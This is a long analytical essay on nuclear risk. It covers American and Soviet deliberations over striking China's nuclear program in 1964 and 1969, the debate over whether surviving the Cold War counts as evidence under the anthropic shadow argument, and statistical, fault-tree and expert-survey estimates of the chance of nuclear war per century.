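The most influential work came from Robert Johnson, a State Department planner. He concluded in 1963 that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could destroy China and China could not do the same in return. In April 1964 he examined possible ways to attack China's nuclear sites. American bombers would need a great many flights, Taiwan's air force could not destroy the sites alone, and there were no suitable agents inside China. A hundred commandos might wreck a site but not destroy it completely.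 Even a successful attack would probably delay China by only four or five years, after which it might rebuild underground. Johnson admitted that the delay would have one large benefit, removing India's most immediate reason to build a bomb.

Bundy was more tempted by a strike on China's nuclear program than he later admitted. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* reports that he wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about the possibility. Burr and Richelson give the words as "I'm for it" and think he may have meant that he favored studying the idea further. In 1988 Bundy dismissed the discussion as talk without serious planning.

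On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers agreed that it was better to let China test a nuclear bomb than to attack without provocation, but they left open the possibility of joint action with Moscow. Ten days later Bundy raised the idea again with Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, who took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested its first bomb on 16 October. The American election was less than three weeks away, and Johnson was campaigning as the candidate of peace, which gave him another reason to avoid a new war.

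American intelligence had meanwhile been wrong about how China would make its bomb. Analysts expected a plutonium weapon and thought they had found the reactor at Baotou, but no plutonium reactor was there. China used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that the analysts believed was behind schedule, so a raid on Baotou alone would have started a conflict with China without stopping its bomb. The State Department's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program*, an estimate from July 1963, had noted substantial gaps in the available information. In August 1964 the analysts still expected no test before the end of the year.

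### The Soviet soundings of 1969

Five years later the Soviets in turn raised the idea of a strike on China. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and by August the two sides were fighting on the border of Xinjiang, the region that contains China's nuclear test site. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a junior Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Soviet officials also hinted at an attack to foreign communist parties. In September Victor Louis, a Moscow journalist with links to the KGB, wrote in a London newspaper about a possible strike.

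President Nixon had told the National Security Council on 14 August, four days before that lunch, that it was not in America's interest to see China crushed. On 5 September the State Department's Elliot Richardson said publicly that the United States would be deeply concerned if the Sino-Soviet quarrel became a major war. A Chinese article claimed in 2010 that Nixon had threatened to attack Soviet cities, but no American document released so far supports it.

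The soundings may have been a bluff. Davydov was junior enough that Moscow could disown him, and the soundings put pressure on China whether or not anyone meant to act on them. China had been refusing to negotiate over the border, but on 11 September the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met Zhou Enlai at Beijing airport, and border talks began on 20 October. Chinese leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave the capital that month and put their forces on alert.

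Waltz's supporters could point out that China had a small arsenal, including a hydrogen bomb tested in 1967, and that the Soviet Union did not attack. But China also had some 800 million people and a very large army, so Soviet leaders had good reason to fear a land war even if they could destroy every warhead. The crisis shows that a nuclear power could still openly consider disarming a weaker one by force several years after the weaker one's first test. It also shows why joint enforcement was so difficult. Washington wanted to act in 1963 and Moscow did not, and in 1969 their positions were reversed.

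### Were the governments right to refuse?

Given what officials knew at the time, the case against war with the Soviet Union was strong. They knew they had few bombs and poor maps, which Russell did not, and from 1949 they had the Harmon report. The Chinese case was closer, because the United States clearly had the strength to attack. But Robert Johnson had good reason to think that the benefit would be temporary and the danger of waiting would be modest, and his superiors knew that they might be missing targets.

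Johnson's forecast has so far proved more accurate than that of Kennedy, who had expected a Chinese test to be perhaps the worst event of the 1960s. China promised never to use nuclear weapons first and kept a small arsenal for decades. But India did develop a bomb, partly in response to China's, and Pakistan followed India. An assessment of the decision not to attack China in 1964 should include both its benefits and the danger that India and Pakistan have created for each other.

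The absence of a Soviet–American nuclear war is strong evidence against the view that such a war was almost certain, but much weaker evidence against a 30% chance of one. Under the expected-loss argument, a 30% chance of a vast war could in theory justify starting a small one. The proposals fail more clearly because of how little an attack could have achieved. If each raid on China had delayed its weapons program by four or five years, keeping the country disarmed from 1964 until now would have taken a dozen or more raids.

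To keep a strict monopoly, Washington would have had to stop Britain and France as well as China. Groves had made an exception for trusted allies, but once they had the bomb, the United States could no longer have controlled every use of it.

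## Whether having survived counts as evidence

Eighty-one years without a nuclear war count against the view that one was almost certain, but only if survivors may treat their own survival as evidence. Some writers think they may not, because nobody would be left to observe a world that had destroyed itself. This is called the observation selection effect.

In *How good is humanity at coordination?* (2020), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris described two camps among people who work on preventing human extinction. His own camp concludes that humans are probably unfit to handle extremely dangerous technology, citing the near misses and projects such as the Soviet "dead hand", a system for retaliating even if the country's leaders were dead. The other camp concludes that humanity handles such technology well, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war or set one off by accident since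 1945. Shlegeris raised the subject because the two camps also disagreed about the risk of an AI catastrophe.

The optimist in Shlegeris's post distrusts stories about narrow escapes and prefers questions that people could have bet on in 1945, such as how many nuclear weapons would be fired in the next fifty years. Shlegeris admits he would have lost that bet, since he might have given the peaceful outcome only a 30% chance. But he thinks he would have won most of the others, such as whether anyone would build a doomsday machine. He suspects optimists would have given many reckless acts about a 5% chance when he would have given them 30%.

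Suppose the optimist had given peace a 90% chance, a figure that is not in the post. Peace was then three times as likely on the optimist's view as on Shlegeris's, but each reckless act that happened was six times as likely on Shlegeris's view. By this scoring, one such act is stronger evidence for Shlegeris's view than the whole peace is for the optimist's. The optimist can answer that, of these bets, only the one on nuclear use concerns what people care about. Governments could be as reckless as Shlegeris thinks and still be unlikely to cause a catastrophe, if something reliably stops their mistakes from spreading.

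Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied to Shlegeris that the lack of really bad failures points to some filter that makes them unlikely, even if nobody knows what it is. A filter that nobody can identify is hard to rely on, because nobody can check whether it still works. Another commenter objected that observer selection might explain part of this apparent filter. Shah replied that it could explain the absence of catastrophes that kill nearly everyone, but hardly the absence of man-made ones that kill 10% of humanity. His strongest counterexample, the Second World War, killed about 2%.

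### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, put the worry about missing observers into mathematical form. They were writing mainly about natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. In their simplest model, *P* is the chance that a catastrophe happened in some past period, and *Q* is the chance that humans survive it if it does. People alive today can find the catastrophe in their past only if it happened and humans survived, so the chance that they find it is

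*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

Suppose the probability of a catastrophe, *P*, is 50%, and the probability of surviving one, *Q*, is 10%. Out of 200 inhabited planets, 100 suffer a catastrophe and only ten of those survive, leaving 110 inhabited. Only ten of the 110, or about 9%, have a catastrophe in their past. Inhabitants who took 9% as the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. That factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to cause extinction. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that nobody could observe.

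They used this reasoning against a well-known argument that particle accelerators are safe. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had pointed out that the Earth and Moon have survived billions of years of natural collisions at much higher energies. But if such a collision could destroy the planet, every observer would live on a planet that had escaped, however rare escape was. For some dangers, we can look for evidence elsewhere, such as craters on the Moon or exploding stars in other galaxies.

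Sandberg, in *Observer selection effects*, applied the idea to nuclear war. In his model, international tension rises or falls in random steps, with equal odds of each, and at the highest level a war may break out that leaves no observers. Survivors see more steps towards safety than towards danger in their past, despite the equal odds. Their past looks more peaceful in deadlier versions of the model. Recent steps are less distorted, because a world that has only just become dangerous has had little time for such a war to start. Sandberg thinks a weaker form of this bias remains if a war leaves far fewer observers rather than none, and that estimates of nuclear risk may therefore be too low.

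### Thomas's reply

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas denies that the missing histories bias the estimate. He argues that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and that it does not matter in itself that they could not easily have had different evidence.

Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on Earth after a long series of periods, each with some chance of a supervolcanic eruption. Jack knows how deadly eruptions are and wants to estimate how often they happen. Jill lives on Mars and studies the same geological record. She would be there to study it whatever happened on Earth, so she can treat it like a series of coin tosses. Jack knows everything relevant that Jill knows. They differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should affect anyone's estimate of how often eruptions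 happen.

Jack has two pieces of evidence: life has lasted this long, and the record contains a certain number of eruptions. Thomas thinks the shadow argument takes the first for granted and draws conclusions only from the second. An invented case shows how much difference this makes. Suppose each eruption has a 90% chance of ending life, and that Earth has come through eleven periods with one eruption. Compare a true rate of one eruption every two periods with a rate of one in eleven:

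| Evidence | Rate it favours | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Life lasted eleven periods | One in eleven | About 280 to 1 |
| There was one eruption, given that life lasted | One in two | About 4 to 1 |
| Both together | One in eleven | About 72 to 1 |

The shadow argument relies only on the middle row. When both pieces of evidence are considered, the best estimate is the rate in the record. Thomas compares the mistake to diagnosing a patient from a test result without considering how common the disease is.

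The usual analogy for the anthropic shadow is a fishing net with six-inch holes, which will catch no small fish however many the pond contains. Thomas replies that the inference depends on why the net has those holes. If someone designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes are evidence that there are no small fish. In the same way, the existence of people who can read the record is evidence about how dangerous the past was. Toby Crisford made much the same argument earlier, in *Against Anthropic Shadow*.

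### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Thomas assumes that Jill can use ordinary odds even though eruptions affect how many people ever live. This depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, which philosophers dispute. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from some group of observers, called a reference class. Under the *self-indication assumption*, they should treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Thomas thinks that in normal situations people should match their beliefs to the known chances, whichever rule is right for stranger ones. He accepts that this is controversial, and notes that earlier writers on the anthropic shadow did not explicitly discuss which rule to use.

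The choice between the two rules matters less than one might expect. Trammell compared them in a comment on *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose 2024), an Effective Altruism Forum post that shared Thomas's paper. In his example, the yearly risk of extinction is either one half or one tenth, both seem equally likely at first, and the world can last at most two years. Under either rule, someone who reaches the second year should lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to about 36%, as in ordinary statistics. Keeping it at 50% would require a rule that first picks a moment in history and then considers only worlds with people alive at that moment. Trammell doubted that anyone endorses such a rule.

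Lukas Finnveden replied that the two rules, self-sampling and self-indication, give slightly different answers if there are many planets. In a similar case with two planets, self-sampling gives about 38.5% and self-indication about 35.7%. Another commenter, Will Howard, raised an objection based on a game in which a player loses as soon as a red ball comes out of a jar. Anyone still playing will have seen only green balls, he argued, and so should not trust them as evidence. He then simulated the game, found that ordinary updating gave the best strategy, and withdrew the objection.

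### A worked example

Suppose the world is one of two kinds, equally likely at the start. In the safe kind, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe between 1945 and now was 5%. In the dangerous kind it was 60%. No catastrophe has happened, an outcome with a 95% chance in the safe kind and a 40% chance in the dangerous kind. Ordinary updating therefore raises the chance that the world is safe to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40) = 70%

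If survival is no evidence, the figure stays at 50%. *We live in the luckiest timeline* takes that position, arguing that survival gives "basically zero insight" into the probability of existential risks. Stuart Armstrong, in *Anthropics made easy?*, reports that five of the seven people he asked also denied that surviving the Cold War was evidence that it had been less dangerous. He traces the mistake to the fact that humanity must have survived for people to be discussing the question, whether the Cold War was safe or dangerous. But the question is how likely it is that the Cold War was safe, given that humanity survived. Survival was more likely if the Cold War was safe, so it is some evidence of safety.

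A compromise is to give survival less weight as evidence the larger the share of observers a catastrophe would remove. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* applies this to mutually assured destruction, the form of deterrence in which each side can destroy the other. It treats histories without a war as over-represented by the ratio of today's population to the population a war would have left.

Suppose there are 100 planets of each kind, and a catastrophe removes 90% of the people on a planet. Of the safe planets, 95 escape and five keep a tenth of their people. That leaves 95.5 planets' worth of people, 99.5% of whom have no catastrophe in their past. Of the dangerous planets, 40 escape and 60 keep a tenth of their people. That leaves 46 planets' worth of people, 87% of whom have no catastrophe in their past. These percentages are close, so finding no catastrophe in one's own past is only weak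 evidence of which kind of planet one is on. It raises the chance that the world is safe only from 50% to 53%.

| Share of observers a catastrophe removes | Chance that the world is the safe kind |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 90% | 53% |
| All | 50% |

This calculation compares percentages and leaves out the totals. The safe planets have about twice as many people as the others, 95.5 planets' worth against 46. Anyone who counts being alive as evidence, as the self-indication assumption requires, returns to 70% in every row. The discount follows from self-sampling only if the reference class is people alive now and both kinds of outcome actually exist somewhere, on other planets or in other histories. These are strong assumptions, and Thomas's case for ordinary updating is more convincing.

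### Most nuclear wars would leave many observers

Even if one accepts the discount, it should be very small for most nuclear wars. A war that killed 10 million people, the threshold for a nuclear catastrophe, would have reduced the world's population in 1962 by about a third of 1%. If a war had left today's population a third smaller, the figure in the example would fall only from 70% to 66%. The population might also have partly recovered since a war in the 1960s, which would further weaken the effect. How many people a large war would kill is a separate, disputed question.

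If one warhead had exploded by accident in North Carolina in 1961, or an army had fired a few on a battlefield, almost everyone would have survived. The fact that only survivors can study the record therefore cannot explain why it contains no such events after 1945. Every nuclear war has to begin with a first nuclear explosion, so a low rate of nuclear explosions implies a low rate of nuclear wars. This argument fails only if almost any first explosion would have led to a war that killed nearly everyone. Shah conceded that his position would be considerably weaker if most risks were all-or-nothing in this way.

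The choice of reference class can still change the answer. People who write about nuclear risk live mostly in countries that would have been targets. If a war would kill a third of humanity but 90% of those writers, the discounted figure is 66% or 53%, depending on whose survival counts. One commenter on Shlegeris's post suggested that even a war with many survivors could distort the record, if most people like us live in computer simulations and nobody simulates ruined worlds. The commenter later doubted that this should affect anyone's decisions.

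The choice of rule matters much more for extinction. Another commenter on the post compared two hypotheses about human competence, each given a 50% chance at the start. If humans are competent, there is a 70% chance that everyone survives, a 20% chance that only one person in twenty does, and a 10% chance that everyone dies. If they are less competent, the 70% and 10% are swapped. When everyone survives, the chance that humans are competent rises to 87.5% under self-indication, but only to about 52% under self-sampling among people now alive. The commenter chose the numbers for illustration and thought extinction much less likely than they imply. Still, anyone unsure which rule is right has reason to put less weight on survival when estimating the risk of extinction.

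### Near misses as evidence

Observer selection also does not explain historically why the superpowers did not fight. *Anthropics doesn't explain why the Cold War stayed Cold* compares the idea to telling someone drenched by a sprinkler that dry people do not ask why they are wet, which may be true but does not explain who turned on the sprinkler. A Martian historian would want to know what the leaders, officers and machines on Earth had done.

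Near misses are useful evidence because people survive them, and selection does not easily distort their number. Suppose half of all decades contain a serious crisis. If each crisis had a 10% chance of ending in extinction, survivors would find crises in 47% of past decades, close to the true rate of 50%. If the chance were 90%, they would find them in only 9%. Someone who believes in the anthropic shadow can therefore still treat the count as roughly accurate, unless most such crises end in extinction.

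However, counting crises does not show how likely each one was to become a war. Sandberg points out that nobody can learn from the past how often crises become wars, because none did in any history with survivors. Estimating the likelihood from how many crises ended harmlessly uses survival as evidence again, so anyone who discounts survival has to discount this estimate too. The alternative is to judge each incident by the safeguards that remained, although Shah warns that "stories you hear are likely sensationalized".

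Near misses can still change the result of the worked example. Suppose a dangerous world that had escaped catastrophe would be twice as likely as a safe one to have a record as alarming as the real one. The chance that the world is safe then falls from 70% to 54%, or from 50% to 33% for someone who ignores survival as evidence. The factor of two is invented, and much of the disagreement between the two camps is about what it should be. A reader who thinks the stories are exaggerated would put it close to one, which leaves the chance of a safe world near 70%. A reader who finds them as damning as Shlegeris does might put it at four, which would lower that chance to 37% even when survival is fully counted as evidence.

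## Estimating the chance of nuclear war per century

The simplest way to estimate the risk of nuclear war is to count the years without one, assuming that survivors can learn about the risk from their own survival. Researchers have also extrapolated from past wars, asked experts for their odds, and multiplied the frequency of crises by the chance that one escalates. The estimates range from about 2% to 95% per century, partly because they are not all for the same event.

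### Seventy-seven years without a nuclear war

At least two states have had nuclear weapons since the Soviet test of 1949, and in the 77 years since then there has been no nuclear war. This count leaves out Hiroshima and Nagasaki, because a war in which only one side has the bomb is a poor guide to one in which both do. How surprising the peace is depends on the yearly risk:

| Chance of nuclear war per year | Chance of 77 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next century |
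|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 2% | 21% | 87% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% |

If the chance of nuclear war had been 5% a year, the chance of going eighty years without one would have been about 2%, so the record is strong evidence against rates that high. It is much less useful for telling low rates apart. Eighty years without nuclear war is only about twice as likely at 0.1% a year as at 1%, although the chance of war over the next hundred years is about 10% at the lower rate and 63% at the higher one.

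Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer best known for his work on cryptography, puts the chance of nuclear war at about 1% a year, by which he means anything from 0.3% to 3%. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, Hellman (2020) argues that 10% is almost surely too high, since it would have left less than one chance in 500 of getting through sixty years of mutual deterrence. He thinks 0.1% is too low, because it would mean that present policies could continue for about a thousand years before a full-scale nuclear war. His case against 0.1% rests on intuition rather than evidence. Hellman reports that most of the roughly one thousand people he has informally asked share this intuition, but the years without nuclear war fit 0.1% slightly better than 1%.

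A Bayesian calculation does not have to settle on a single rate. It starts from a *prior*, a set of weights on all the possible rates, and moves weight towards the rates that made the observed peace likely. Suppose the prior weight on a yearly rate *λ* is proportional to *λ*^(*a* − 1), where *a* is a number that the analyst chooses. After 77 years without a war, the weights follow a gamma distribution with shape *a* and rate parameter 77, or Gamma(*a*, 77). Averaging over that distribution, the chance of at least one nuclear war in the next hundred years is

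P = 1 − (77/177)^*a*

where 177 is the 77 years already past plus the 100 to come. Setting *a* = 1 treats every rate as equally plausible beforehand and gives 56%. Setting *a* = 0.5, which statisticians often do when they know little, puts more weight on low rates and gives 34%. Someone who leaned much more strongly towards low rates, with *a* = 0.1, would get 8%. Seventy-seven years are too few to overrule the starting assumption.

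These figures are lower than those you get by applying a single average rate to the whole century. With *a* = 1, the average rate is 1/77, or 1.3% a year, and a constant 1.3% would give a 73% chance of war instead of 56%. A simpler case shows why. Suppose the annual rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, which averages 1%. The chance of war within a century is 10% at the low rate and 85% at the high one, or about 47% overall. If the rate were known to be 1%, the chance would be 63%. The low rate reduces that chance by more than the high rate increases it, because war is already more likely than not at 1%.

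No neutral prior can settle the matter. Two commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, Peter and Josh, made this point about forecasts for Ukraine that began by treating all outcomes as equally likely. If a nuclear exchange contained to one battlefield, to a region, or to the whole country counts as three outcomes, containment looks probable before anyone has considered any evidence.

The calculation also covers any nuclear war between states, however small. A nuclear catastrophe is presumably less likely, since some nuclear wars would end before killing 10 million people.

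### Multiplying out the steps to war

Near misses could add information that a count of peaceful years leaves out. Hellman illustrates this in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* with Concorde, the supersonic airliner. No one had died in a Concorde crash until July 2000, but its tyres had failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. That July, a tyre burst, a tank ruptured, the fuel caught fire and the plane crashed. The first two steps had happened before, and engineers could have estimated the likelihood of the other two from fires on other aircraft.

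Hellman published a calculation of this kind for nuclear war in 2008. He considered only crises over Cuba and divided the path to war into four steps, which Hellman (2012), in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, later explained for students:

| Step | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could cause a crisis over Cuba | 6% a year | Three such events in 50 years |
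| It becomes a major crisis | 1 in 3 | One of the three did |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10–50% | Participants' opinions about 1962 |
| The use grows into full-scale war | 10–50% | Hellman's judgement |

The three events were the American missiles in Turkey, which led to the crisis of 1962; Ronald Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again; and American plans for missile defences in Eastern Europe. Multiplying the probabilities of each step gives an annual chance of 0.2% to 1% that someone uses a nuclear weapon, and an annual chance of 0.02% to 0.5% of full-scale war.

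The first two steps use historical data, but together they amount to one crisis in fifty years, which is too few to estimate a rate precisely. The chance of exactly one crisis in fifty years is about one in five if such crises come every 20 years on average, and also about one in five if they come every 200 years.

For the third step, Hellman had two estimates to draw on, Kennedy's of between one in three and even, and McGeorge Bundy's of about 1 in 100. He set Bundy's aside because Kennedy's advisers did not know about the Soviet nuclear torpedoes or battlefield warheads. That is a good reason to raise Bundy's figure, but not necessarily to 10%. If Bundy was right, the risk of full-scale war falls to between 0.002% and 0.01% a year. Hellman's later estimates have the same weakness. In his later chapter, he suggests a chance of about 25% that the submarine B-59 would fire its torpedo, because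 one of the two officers involved wanted to. Witnesses disagree about what the officers said, so this figure is close to a guess.

Hellman calls his range a lower bound because it covers only one way for a war to begin. It would be a lower bound if each of his four estimates were right or too low. But if he overstated the chance of escalation by a factor of ten, the risks he left out, such as Berlin, Korea and false alarms, might only offset that error.

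Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, studied a different route to war, in which American or Russian leaders launch because of a false alarm. They used a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of failures that must all occur, and adds the rates of paths that could each cause the disaster alone.

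Their tree separates calm periods from crises. They assume that in calm periods each country wants evidence from both satellites and radar before it considers launching, but that one kind may be enough in a crisis. Their main version allows some chance that leaders would believe a false alarm even when relations were good, and an alternative version rules this out.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a serious false alarm occurs every two years and the countries are in crisis 2% of the time. In calm periods, 5% of alarms reach the leader, who launches in response to one in 1,000 of those. In a crisis, half reach the leader, who launches in response to one in ten. The yearly risk of a launch is then about 0.05%, and 95% of it comes from crises. If the leader would instead launch in response to one in 100 of the alarms received in calm periods, those periods would contribute a third of the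 total risk.

Barrett and colleagues had data on American false alarms from 1977 to 1983 and assumed that Russian systems behaved in roughly the same way. Nobody has comparable data on how leaders would respond to a false alarm, because no leader has ever launched in response to one. Barrett and colleagues therefore gave the uncertain inputs ranges and ran the calculation many times with values drawn at random. This method shows how uncertain the estimate is but doesn't reduce the uncertainty. A fault tree, like a tally of harmless incidents, improves on the count of peaceful years only when analysts have separate evidence about the safeguards, such as test results or standing orders.

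In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) tried to cover every way a nuclear war could start. They described 14 scenarios in which leaders strike first, either on purpose or because they wrongly believe they are retaliating. They also collected 60 historical incidents but did not calculate a probability, which would have required judging how close each incident came to war. They noted that Lewis and Tertrais, both careful specialists, had reached opposite conclusions about this, and they expected any figure to need "considerable guesswork". Bennett also thinks that case studies cannot produce precise estimates of past risks.

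### What the statistics of war can show

Nuclear-armed states could also unintentionally escalate a conventional war into a nuclear one, so the frequency of large wars is relevant. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, proposed in the mid-twentieth century that wars break out at random at a constant average rate, and that their sizes follow a *power law*, in which huge wars are rare but much more common than a bell curve would suggest.

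*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested both ideas on 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, and both fit the data. A new war started every 1.91 years on average. If nothing about the process changes, the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War (about 16.6 million) is 43% per century.

Clauset then asked whether the long peace after 1945 was unusual. Large wars, those with more than about 26,600 battle deaths, had come every 6.2 years before 1940 and every 12.8 years afterwards. He simulated many histories by keeping the starting dates of the real wars and giving each war a size drawn at random from the historical list. Yet 62% of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the real one. The pattern would have to continue for about a hundred years after 2003 to become clear evidence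 of change. In the Nautilus interview *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he gave a range of 100 to 140 years and said that a model with information about who fought and why might shorten that time.

The long peace may be real. Large wars became half as frequent after 1940, but Clauset's test could not distinguish this drop from chance, so it could miss a fairly large improvement. Clauset accepts that the process that produces wars may have changed, though he thinks it cannot have changed dramatically.

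Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts over two thousand years. Those that killed at least 10 million people began 133 years apart on average (136 in Taleb's 2020 book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*), or 52 years apart when deaths are scaled to today's population. If such wars occur at random, the chance of 81 years without one is 54% with an average gap of 133 years and 21% with a gap of 52. The old death tolls are very uncertain. Historians' usual figure of 13 million for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China could be ten times too high. But Cirillo and Taleb found that their main results held when they randomly removed or altered many of the data.

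Scaling war deaths by population is controversial. *On the Decline of War* (Spagat and van Weezel, 2018) reports a downward trend in the size of wars over seventy years. Clauset objects to dividing deaths by world population because the population has grown so fast that this nearly always makes violence appear to decline. His objection is fair when estimating how many people the next war will kill, but less so when estimating any one person's chance of dying in it.

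None of these figures estimates the chance of nuclear war. To get that from Clauset's 43%, an analyst would also need the chance that a war of that size would involve nuclear-armed states and the chance that those states would use nuclear weapons. His model also assumes that nuclear weapons did not change how often states fight, which Waltz disputes. Past wars may also be a poor guide to the size of a future one because, as Cirillo and Taleb point out, people now have the technology to kill a far larger share of humanity than any earlier war did.

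### Asking experts and forecasters

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) conducted the largest survey on the subject, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*. They asked 110 nuclear specialists, 41 *superforecasters* (people with exceptional results in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public for the chance that by 2045 nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The last column below converts the median answers to a chance per century, assuming that the yearly risk stays constant.

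| Group | Median, by 2045 | Middle half of the answers | Median, per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1–18.5% | 22% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15–2.3% | 5% |
| Public | 10% | 1–35% | 39% |

The experts' answers varied widely. Converted in the same way, the middle half ran from 5% to 62% per century. Experts who gave high figures cited tension between nuclear powers, new military technology and the weakening of arms control. Those who gave low figures argued that nuclear weapons had not been used in war since 1945 and that the threat of retaliation deters attacks. Some added that 10 million deaths would require attacks on major cities, which they thought unlikely even in a nuclear war.

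Superforecasters have a better claim to accuracy than most people, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for their skill comes mainly from questions that resolved within one to six months. Nobody knows whether that skill extends to rare events two decades away. Experts also have a mixed record. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar asked 79 specialists about the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and their median answer was 20%. No attack occurred. That outcome is consistent with a 20% forecast, so it neither proves the specialists wrong nor gives a reason to trust them.

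A comparison with an earlier tournament suggests how imprecise these small numbers are. In 2022, 88 superforecasters gave a median estimate of 4% for nuclear weapons killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, or about 0.05% a year. Superforecasters in 2024 gave roughly the same annual rate for 10 million deaths, although killing a tenth of humanity would mean about eighty times as many deaths and must be less likely. Different people answered in different years, but their estimates for events so different in size should still have differed noticeably.

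Discussion does not seem to bring specialists and superforecasters closer to agreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups argued for four months in the 2022 tournament, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither materially changed the other's views.

Narrower questions do not help much. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops at which 36 experts estimated how particular crises involving North Korea, Russia or China might escalate. They disagreed enormously about both the probabilities and the most likely paths to escalation. The report also cites a March 2022 exercise in which eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon in London during the following month. The highest estimate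 was four million times the lowest. Nuclear forecasters cannot learn from checking thousands of past forecasts against what happened, as weather forecasters do.

The 2024 survey is still the best available, but its participants gave their forecasts between March and May 2024, before the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, the two wars over Iran's nuclear programme and the end of New START. Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), which announces an October 2025 seminar, describes an article version of the survey with the same medians of 5% and 1%.

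In 2019 Luisa Rodriguez of the research group Rethink Priorities combined historical evidence, expert surveys and forecasts, and estimated the chance of any nuclear war at about 1.1% a year and of one between the United States and Russia at 0.38%. Her figures are often quoted, but they predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They also don't independently confirm the other methods' results, because she averaged several of the same kinds of evidence.

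### Why the estimates differ so much

Converting the estimates to a century makes them easier to compare:

| Estimate | Event | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill 10 million | 5% |
| Experts, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill 10 million | 22% |
| Hellman, Cuban crises only | Full-scale nuclear war | 2–39% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2019 | US–Russian nuclear war | 32% |
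| Bayesian calculation, *a* = 0.5 or 1 | Any nuclear war | 34–56% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2019 | Any nuclear war | 67% |
| Hellman, about 1% a year | Full-scale nuclear war | 26–95% |

Much of the spread comes from the definitions, since a fairly high chance of some nuclear war is consistent with a much lower chance of one that kills 10 million people. In the 2024 survey, the median expert would multiply their forecast of such a catastrophe by four if someone deliberately used a nuclear weapon before 2030. Starting from 5%, that suggests about a 20% chance that such a use would be part of a catastrophe or lead to one by 2045. Multiplying the Bayesian figures of 34% and 56% by 20% gives 7% and 11% per century for a nuclear catastrophe, which is between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from different questions.

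The remaining disagreement is mostly about escalation, which nobody has observed. Hellman's higher range for full-scale war exceeds most estimates for nuclear war of any kind, and it depends on his intuition that a thousand years of deterrence is implausible. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, considers both the likelihood and the consequences of nuclear war highly uncertain. A range of about 5% to 25% per century for a nuclear catastrophe fits the evidence best. The years of peace don't rule out lower figures, but accepting one requires a separate reason to believe that the safeguards are very good.

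Even Hellman's lowest estimate of the risk of nuclear war from crises like the Cuban one, 0.02% a year, is high by the standards of other dangerous technologies. Engineers design modern nuclear power stations to have less than one chance in a million per year of a catastrophic failure. Hellman calculates that deterrence is as risky as living among 200 to 5,000 such stations.

### If the risk is not constant

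Converting any estimate to a chance per century assumes that the next hundred years will be like the period it is based on. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably contained more than a tenth of the risk since 1955. He still uses a constant rate for the future, because nobody knows when the next such month will come. A constant rate is reasonable as an average, but the average may change.

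The estimate also depends on how one treats the Cold War. Someone who thinks it has no bearing on the present has only the 35 years since 1991 to go on. With less evidence of safety, the Bayesian calculation gives a higher chance of nuclear war, 49% or 74% per century instead of 34% or 56%. Someone who thinks each Cold War year was twice as dangerous as a year today can count the 42 years before 1991 as 84, which lowers the estimate to 26% or 46%.

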